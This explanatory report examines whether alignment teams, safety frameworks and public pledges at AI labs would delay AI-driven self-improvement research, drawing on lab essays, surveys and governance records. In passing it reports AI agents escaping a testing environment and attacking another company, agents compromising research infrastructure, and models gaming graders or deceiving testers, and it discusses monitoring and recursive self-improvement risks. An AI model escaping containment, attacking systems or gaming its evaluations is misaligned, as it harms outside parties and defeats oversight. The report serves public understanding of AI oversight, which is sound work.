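# Whether AI labs' alignment commitments would delay self-improvement experiments

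## What a self-improvement experiment is, and how a promise could delay one

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable AI models, and they use their current models to speed up the building of the next ones. All three employ teams to work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend and accept human oversight. They have also published safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous abilities each company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. It is unclear whether the alignment work and the policies would lead any of these companies to delay AI-driven research because it looked too risky.

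To build a model, a lab first trains a large neural network to predict text, then trains it further until it can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks as an agent. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and an automatic grader scores the attempt. The training software then adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An RL run is one stretch of such training. A grader can reward only what it can detect, so a model may learn to score well in ways its developers didn't want, a problem that takes up much of alignment researchers' time.

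A lab's staff often use a model before customers can. During this internal deployment, a model can do harm without ever going on sale. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### From writing code to closing the loop

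A self-improvement experiment is work in which an AI system does a substantial part of the research or engineering that makes AI systems more capable. In the mildest case, a model writes code that an engineer requests and then checks. A more independent model runs experiments that a person specifies, editing a training program, launching it, reading the result and trying again. A model with some research judgement picks which experiments are worth running. The most extreme case is a closed loop, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor, the successor does the same, and people contribute little or nothing. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

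Some people hope, Kahn writes, that the closed loop would produce a breakthrough in alignment. Many safety researchers fear that other abilities would improve faster than alignment and that AI systems would soon be beyond human control. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, describes one way this could happen, in which the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as each model builds the next. OpenAI concedes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to get to full RSI safely.

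The research group Epoch AI has tried to mark positions along this range in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides a frontier lab's work into six phases (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing, communicating) and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5. At 2, the AI assists while a person does most of the work. At 3, it collaborates, doing large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and at 5 it completes the whole task alone. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective, but they show that a single lab can occupy several positions at once, with AI leading on code and contributing almost nothing when the lab decides what to work on.

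Whether a lab could delay a piece of work depends on where the work falls on this range. A lab can delay an experiment that a team has designed, scheduled and booked computing time for by moving its start date, but it could delay its engineering staff's everyday use of a coding agent only by taking the tool away. A promise to hold back can therefore delay large RL runs and named projects much more easily than the steady flow of AI-written code, even though the code may account for a good part of the speedup.

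### How far it has gone at Anthropic

Anthropic gives figures for most of the range in its June essay, with caveats that tend to drop out when others repeat the numbers.

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Before the coding agent Claude Code launched in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure covers lines that went into production and that Anthropic's software could trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from automatic generators. The company's leaders have also given an estimate of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

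The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because a line count does not measure quality. Staff are unlikely to pad their code deliberately, since the company does not reward them for line counts, but a model may well use more lines than a person would for the same job.

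In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about how much AI raised their productivity. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have been working on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI model. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought hard about biases in their answers and developers are known to overrate how much AI helps them. A survey published in May by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, supports this doubt. Its respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work as of March. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew of the earlier findings on overestimation.

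Anthropic repeats one test with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns that it shouldn't be read as a speedup of real training. The comparison between models is more reliable, because the task is the same and the goal and scoring were fixed in advance. It shows that Claude went from roughly a skilled person's level to far above it in under a year.

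Evidence that Claude can choose experiments is weaker. Anthropic has had agents carry out an alignment experiment in which people supplied only the problem and the scoring. It also showed Claude models the work leading up to 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that Claude is getting better at choosing next steps, but the 64% is not evidence that it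 has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

None of these figures measures the speed of AI progress as a whole. The essay cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If coding took half of the effort and became eight times faster, the whole would become about 1.8 times faster. Even instantaneous coding would make it only twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into one such limit, since its people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

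Estimates differ on how much a faster workforce speeds up research. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as help worth as much to the company as having its employees work five times faster. It cautions that research would not necessarily go five times faster, because labour is only one input. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold acceleration of labour would about double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic expected a much smaller effect, estimating that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework uses a doubling of overall progress, attributable to AI, as one of its thresholds, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right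 now*.

### Measurements since June

In September Anthropic proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that the public should be able to track how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. It also reported that, on Epoch AI's scale, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher, and Claude did none of it autonomously. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the ratings.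 Because the company's own model rated its share of the work, there is reason to trust the direction of the change more than the exact percentage.

Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing puts Claude's share of new code above 90%. It is hard to tell whether the share has grown since May or is being counted more loosely, because Anthropic's leaders were already using the same number in the spring for a broader category of code.

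OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take an experienced person a few days. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure counts the hours agents ran, including any that produced nothing useful, so it does not measure research output, though Kahn describes it as three days' worth. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failing 75% of complex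 coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models.

An outside estimate of the overall pace came out in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that AI assistance tentatively accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included in the comparison. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,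 so readers have to take much of the result on trust. This is still better evidence than a staff poll, and it puts the effect on research as a whole well below the eightfold and fiftyfold figures from June.

At both companies, AI does much of the building and running, but people still make most of the decisions. OpenAI states that its people set research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". A promise to hold back works through the people who make such decisions, so if people make fewer of them, anyone will have fewer occasions to invoke the promise.

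### Three kinds of commitment

Labs have committed themselves to safety in three ways that differ a good deal in force.

An alignment programme is a publicly announced team with a budget and a research agenda. It produces knowledge, such as better tests for misbehaviour or better ways to monitor agents at work. Announcing the team does not oblige the company to wait for the team's results. The company would have to wait only if it also gave the team some say over what everyone else may run.

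A safety framework is closer to a rule. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each defines capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the lab is supposed to add safeguards or halt, including one for AI that does AI research or greatly speeds it up. The labs adopted these policies voluntarily and can amend them. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped a central promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

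A one-off pledge is a statement in an essay, interview or blog post about what the company would do. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. OpenAI promised in September to slow or stop work on systems it finds it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Such pledges can be sincere and still leave nearly all their terms undefined. Anthropic's essay says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. OpenAI's pledge falls short of that standard because OpenAI alone judges when a risk has become unacceptable and when it has passed.

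### From promise to delay

For any commitment to delay an experiment, and for the public to know it did, the following has to happen.

1. Someone inside the lab has the resources to find the danger and the standing to object before the work starts.
2. A written rule fixes the point at which the work must stop.
3. A measurement shows that the lab has reached that point.
4. The company's leaders accept the cost of stopping.
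5. Someone outside can check that the work really stopped.

An alignment programme can provide some of the measurements and someone to object to the experiment. A safety framework provides the rule for when to delay it. Pledges mainly affect how willing a lab's leaders are to accept a delay, because breaking a public promise does some harm to their reputation.

Several of these steps already warrant scrutiny, including the one about resources. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in one week of July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research and development, and AI-driven research took about 12%. The 6% is a poor guide to overall effort because, as Anthropic points out, safety research generally needs less computing power than training does. But it does give a sense of how much of the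 company's computing power is available to the people who might object.

It is also hard to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a lab and a well-informed outsider can disagree about this, even the clearest rule may fail to start a delay.

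Investors who buy shares in a fast-growing company have a financial stake in its not stopping. Anthropic published its June essay a week after filing confidentially for a stock-market listing, at a valuation of $965 billion, and Nolan notes that three of the main labs were expected to go public.

Suppose each of the four internal steps had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it had held. The lab would then delay in about 41% of the cases that called for it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a lab full of conscientious people might still fail to stop. A lab can delay an experiment without an outside check, but without one, leaders who quietly carry on face no penalty, and rivals have no reason to believe an announced delay.

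An incident can also cause a delay, because it forces leaders to decide whether to continue even if no model has crossed a threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its RL training because its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. The pause shows that leaders will stop work after something has gone wrong, but a commitment to delay a risky experiment requires them to stop while the harm is only predicted.

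### What would count as restraint

Statements of willingness to slow down are easy to find. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. Kahn observes that in the same essay, Pachocki gave the need for defensive systems as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Nobody could predict from these two statements what OpenAI would do about a particular experiment. Better evidence would be a lab delaying, for safety reasons and to its own disadvantage, work that would otherwise have gone ahead.

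A postponement fails that test if the lab had no free chips for the experiment, because the lab has given up nothing. It also fails if the run stopped because the training code was unstable, since the motive is then engineering, even if the announcement mentions safety. The hardest part for outsiders to establish is whether the work would otherwise have gone ahead, because they need to know the lab's plans. A dated schedule would help, as would a record of computing use before and after the decision.

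OpenAI has published a record of that sort. On August 7, 2026, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the RL workloads OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers had evidently found other uses for the chips. The restriction still slowed research somewhat, since they presumably turned to work they had ranked lower, but the Astra figure alone would greatly overstate the slowdown in OpenAI's research.

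The test can also miss restraint, because a lab may set aside a dangerous idea in a meeting and never mention it. A lab that has delayed nothing may not yet have faced an experiment that warranted a delay. The absence of known delays therefore counts against the commitments only to the extent that such experiments have come up.

Delayed releases are more visible than delayed experiments, and labs tend to get credit for them, but they are weaker evidence that a promise would delay self-improvement work. Companies postpone products for many reasons, including unfinished features and a shortage of chips to serve customers, so the motive is harder to identify. A delay may also do the lab little harm or even help it, since rivals can't study the model while the lab's own researchers go on using it. Most importantly, by the time a lab is deciding on a release, it has finished training the model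 and may already be using it to develop the next one. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, and the company's charts mark a period of internal access before the model's release. Holding the model back for longer would have protected the public from misuse by outsiders without slowing the self-improvement work inside Anthropic.

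## What the alignment programmes promised and what power they had

A lab's own alignment team is the obvious group to object to a risky experiment. The best-documented example is OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company announced in 2023 with a deadline and a pledge of computing power, then dissolved less than a year later.

### The plan of July 2023

Superalignment was OpenAI's name for the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, set out to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Leike said this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’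 AI* (2023), and most of the existing alignment team joined him.

Sutskever and Leike expected the alignment methods of the day to fail on systems far more capable than people. OpenAI trained its chatbots partly by having people rate answers and rewarding the model for the kinds they rated highly. People can rate a recipe or a short program, but nobody can reliably rate the work of a far more capable system, because a flawed plan may look as good as a sound one.

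They planned to solve this by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human researcher, running it on vast amounts of computing power, and using it to work out how to align stronger systems. The team would first need a way to train such a system, with other AI models helping people to judge its work. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and test whether its checks detected them.

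OpenAI's main alignment programme therefore depended on AI learning to do AI research. In the announcement, OpenAI called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem", and a system good enough to work on it would presumably also be good at making models more capable. OpenAI did not promise to hold back its other work until the team succeeded. It came closest in a footnote that defined success as evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. If the team could not reach a very high level of confidence, its leaders hoped that their findings would let OpenAI and others "plan appropriately", but they did not say whether the plan might include stopping.

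### How the team ended

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever left the board. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that Sutskever never returned to work and had no further part in directing the team. In December the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one.

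Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Explaining his resignation on X, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that, for months, his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and had found its research harder and harder to do. The team was supposed to act as a check on the researchers building OpenAI's models, but Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike thought it had too little say over the company's work.

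OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Goldman (2024) describes this as folding the team into the company's broader research, and quotes Leike's parting advice to his former colleagues to act "with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing".

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike but took a different view of how to do safety research. They wanted more testing of the models OpenAI was developing and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. This is a respectable position, and many researchers doubt that anyone can learn much about a system that doesn't exist yet. But it meant that the people who controlled the chips valued the team's long-range work less than the team's leaders did, and the team could not overrule them.

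### What became of the 20%

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI sets computing budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity when a new project came up between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused the team's requests for it. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

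All six spoke anonymously, and because they knew the team well, they may have sided with it. But their accounts agree on the main point and fit what Leike said publicly. They disagree about the cause. Five supported Leike's account and said that access to computing power got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. The sixth said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team's resources had depended more on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues than on the public pledge.

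The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. Since the pledge covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured "to date", its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more. For illustration, if the pledge meant 5% a year and OpenAI's computing power tripled annually, the team's share in the fourth year would be less than 0.2% of the company's total.

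That summer, a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it planned to honour the commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the company said it was still upholding the commitment. OpenAI added that it had always meant the computing power for safety work throughout the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this in a post quoted by NDTV, describing the 20% as going to "safety efforts across the entire company".

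OpenAI's 2023 wording only partly supports him. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it never strictly promised the whole amount to Sutskever and Leike. But it pledged the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which the same page distinguished from its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. The pledge is much easier to keep if work on current products counts towards the 20%. The four years also run until July 2027, so on the loosest reading OpenAI cannot have broken its promise yet. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much it has used for safety since.

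### OpenAI's safety teams since then

Alignment research continued at OpenAI under new leaders, but the company lost many of the people doing it. John Schulman, a cofounder who took over the alignment work after Leike, left for Anthropic in August 2024. That month, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left. AGI usually means a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual work.

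In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned as head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, partly because of limits on what he could publish. The team had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI, and OpenAI broke it up. The team's economists went to the company's new chief economist, but Brundage did not say where the rest would go (Fortune, 2024). In the spring of 2025 the head of preparedness, whose staff tested models for dangerous abilities, moved to a junior post building healthcare applications. OpenAI said it had by then put all governance of its safety work under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group.

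OpenAI had also created a mission alignment team in September 2024, led by Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI dissolved it in early 2026, reassigned its seven employees and made Achiam "chief futurist". Gizmodo calls it the apparent successor to superalignment, which seems exaggerated. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is quite different from technical research, and it had under a third as many people as Leike's team at the end. Dissolving it probably harmed alignment research less than its name suggests.

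OpenAI went further in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left after the change, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Achiam had resigned a few days earlier, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left the same month. By mid-August, Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had also left, after less than a year at the company (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, Axios, 2026).

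Senior people change jobs for many reasons, so four departures in one summer do not prove a protest. The merger could even help. It gives a wider role to Glaese, who was already head of alignment, and safety staff who work alongside researchers may hear about a risky project while it is still a proposal. But one executive now answers for both research and safety, and when the two conflict, she can settle the matter without anyone above her learning of the objection. Frequent turnover makes this worse, because an interim head of safety is poorly placed to oppose a major training run.

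### Anthropic's programme

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued much the same research there, including work on automating alignment research. Anthropic's wider programme also includes interpretability, in which researchers examine a neural network's internals to work out what it is doing, and adversarial testing, in which staff or other models try to provoke bad behaviour.

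Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which it publishes its goals. One goal that bears directly on self-improvement experiments is to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Without something similar, a lab whose agents run thousands of experiments would struggle to notice one that had gone wrong. Anthropic also aims to assess Claude's behaviour systematically, and to use interpretability and adversarial testing to check whether the assessments can be trusted.

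Anthropic calls the roadmap's contents public goals on which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". It has met some of them. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched ambitious security research projects, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months early. Both projects concern security and misuse by outsiders, and neither required Anthropic to hold back its own research. They are therefore better evidence that Anthropic funds safety work than that it would stop research for the sake of safety.

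Anthropic has made no pledge like OpenAI's 20% one, so it could cut the share of its research computing power that goes to safety, which was about 6% in that one week of July, without breaking a promise. But it does make a designated official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring that the work of carrying out the policy has enough resources. According to most of Kahn's sources, that job had fallen informally to Sutskever at OpenAI in 2023.

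### Google DeepMind's programme

Google DeepMind's main group in this field is its AGI Safety and Alignment team. In August 2024, the team's leaders wrote that one branch studied how to align future systems and another tested current models for dangerous abilities. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by August 2024. It belonged to a larger safety organisation under Anca Dragan, and its executive sponsor was Shane Legg, a DeepMind cofounder and its chief AGI scientist. A cofounder's backing is valuable, but a team can lose it quickly, as happened with Sutskever at OpenAI.

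In April 2025 Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which runs to about 145 pages and is the fullest account of the lab's agenda. The paper concentrates on misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly does harm that its developers did not intend. It proposes two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, with AI systems helping people to judge its work. The second is to assume that the training may have failed, and so to monitor the model and restrict its access, much as a company would with an employee it could not fully trust.

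Shah and colleagues also find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research in a runaway loop of recursive self-improvement, and warn that this would leave people very little calendar time to notice and respond to a new problem. One of the paper's working assumptions is that abilities will grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go in, which lets researchers test their methods on each generation of models before the next. But if AI multiplies the research effort, progress that is smooth by that measure could still happen within weeks.

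DeepMind's response is to prepare for AI to take over more of the safety work too. It says its approach is not mainly designed for this, but others could adapt it. The plan is close to the bet that Sutskever and Leike made. Safety research might keep up with the loop, but DeepMind's plan, like theirs, sets no point at which the lab would slow the loop to let safety research catch up. The paper is a technical agenda, though, and DeepMind puts its rules for dangerous models in its safety framework.

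### Who can stop an experiment

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend a halt but cannot order one. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, this staff group reviews evidence about a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he appoints makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine that decision, and the board can reverse it. Altman sat on that committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024 but left in September, when the company made it an independent oversight body with authority to delay a model's release.

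Authority over releases does not cover a self-improvement experiment that never leads to a product. The board could still order a halt, but its members have other jobs and would have to learn about the experiment from the executives who had approved it. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*), so these arrangements may change.

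Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer clearer authority over development. The officer is responsible for approving relevant decisions to develop models as well as to deploy them. The officer and the chief executive also make the final decision on each Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of the company's models published every three to six months, and on any plans that depend on it. Anthropic does not say what happens if the two disagree. AI Productivity reports that in 2024 the company gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and its chief science officer, who took over from another cofounder. Colleagues would find it hard to ignore someone of that rank, but an experiment he has to refuse may be part of his own research programme.

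Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the risk rivals already pose, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This may well happen, since Anthropic wrote its current policy around what rivals do. However, if Anthropic starts using a model internally between two reports, it reviews that decision afterwards, in the next report, and a self-improvement experiment could be over by then.

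Anthropic (2026) describes the Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, as a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI. Anthropic designed it to elect, in time, a majority of the company's board, so its greatest power is to choose the directors who oversee the chief executive. That could change the company's direction over months or years, but it's poorly suited to stopping a training run at short notice. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to veto Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It can criticise the company publicly in the closing commentary it contributes to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the Trust in July. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, observes that critics still question the arrangement.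 One reason for doubt is that under the original design of 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Ordinary researchers at Anthropic cannot stop an experiment either, but they have more formal ways to object than OpenAI's staff had in 2024. They can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they like. The company must investigate, and it must tell the board about such reports every quarter. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full, and the executives receive internal criticism of the draft before they approve it. Until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance received the full version. The company then restricted access for reasons of secrecy, which left fewer people well placed to spot a weak argument. A larger limitation is that the reporting channel covers only breaches, so a researcher cannot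 use it to object to an experiment that they believe is reckless but permitted.

DeepMind divides the work between two councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. In 2025 its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, who leads its responsibility work. This council looks at research projects as well as products, so it could in theory examine a self-improvement experiment before it began. The AGI Safety Council, under Legg, studies the risks of very capable systems and recommends safety measures. DeepMind's safety framework leaves approvals to "appropriate" governance bodies and gives these councils as examples, so outsiders can't tell whose refusal would be final, or whether DeepMind's chief executive or Google's leadership could override it. DeepMind has no equivalent of Anthropic's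 Trust.

### Whether influence can replace a veto

A lab can spend heavily on alignment research without listening to its alignment researchers about everything else. OpenAI's superalignment team was led by a cofounder, had a public pledge behind it, and worked on a problem that OpenAI itself described as a possible threat to human existence. It still could not get the chips for its own experiments, let alone a say in other teams' experiments.

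Still, people without a veto often get their way. Alignment researchers produce the evidence executives rely on, and a chief executive who has read that a model deceives its testers will find it awkward to continue the work unchanged. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026 because of warning signs from its own tests. Researchers can also leave, and they are hard to replace. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without that pause. He was judging from outside the company, but its leaders had plausibly made the same calculation after losing so many senior safety staff.

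In November 2023, OpenAI's staff got the board's decision to fire Altman reversed within days by threatening to leave. But they were defending the chief executive, and nearly the whole company joined in. A few dozen alignment researchers trying to stop a profitable line of research would have much less leverage, and many of their colleagues would oppose them.

The resignations of May 2024 are a closer comparison. They embarrassed OpenAI and led to some changes. OpenAI's exit agreement had threatened departing employees' shares if they criticised the company. After journalists exposed it, Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the threat. The senators' questions about computing power followed within months. But the team no longer existed, so it did not get its 20%, and there is no sign that OpenAI delayed any experiment because of the resignations. Daniel Kokotajlo, another safety researcher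 who resigned, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Researchers who resign can warn the public, but they can no longer see the company's plans for new experiments.

Resignations can also speed up competition between labs. Former OpenAI employees, several of them worried about safety, founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now OpenAI's closest competitor. The threat of resignation is somewhat stronger as a result, because no lab wants to train people who then work for a rival. But a wave of resignations may also move the risky work to another lab instead of delaying it.

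The threat probably carries more weight the sooner a lab needs the work. If a lab can't sell a model until alignment staff have fixed its behaviour, they can delay the launch by not finishing. OpenAI's superalignment team was working on systems that might be years away, so the company could lose the team without missing a release. Researchers who object to a self-improvement experiment are likely to be closer to the superalignment team's position, because the danger they fear may not appear in the next product.

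A formal veto could also fail, because its holder could misjudge the risk or a determined chief executive could appoint someone more agreeable. But a veto at least makes disagreement visible, since the executive has to overrule or replace a particular person. An executive can disregard informal influence without leaving such a trace. That influence may also weaken if the 2023 plan succeeds, because a lab whose AI agents do most of its alignment research will have less to fear from a researcher who threatens to quit.

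## Self-improvement experiments that the labs have run

By early 2026 Anthropic was testing how much alignment research its models could do by themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open alignment problem and left them to propose ideas, write code, train models and decide what to try next (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Jan Leike, who had planned an automated alignment researcher at OpenAI, was a co-author. The study came out in April and was the first published case of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish.

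### Nine agents and one alignment problem

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, which Leike's team at OpenAI had worked on. The teacher was a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the student was a newer Alibaba model about eight times its size. In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the student had to learn from those labels.

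Wen and colleagues scored each method by the "performance gap recovered":

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak teacher's accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher picks the preferred reply 60% of the time and a student trained on the correct answers picks it 80% of the time. A method that gets the student to 65% with only the teacher's labels scores (65 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.25. One that gets it to 79% scores 0.95. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

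Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. After five more days and 800 cumulative hours of work, the agents reached 0.97. The agents' computing and model access cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

The agents had several advantages over the researchers. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, and the agents had about seven times as long. The agents also started with the researchers' code and were free to invent methods, while the researchers had kept to existing ones. And they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made the test more like a practice exam. The agents were clearly effective, but the gap between 0.23 and 0.97 exaggerates how much better they were than people. The low price is more striking, because a lab could afford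 to run hundreds of such projects at once.

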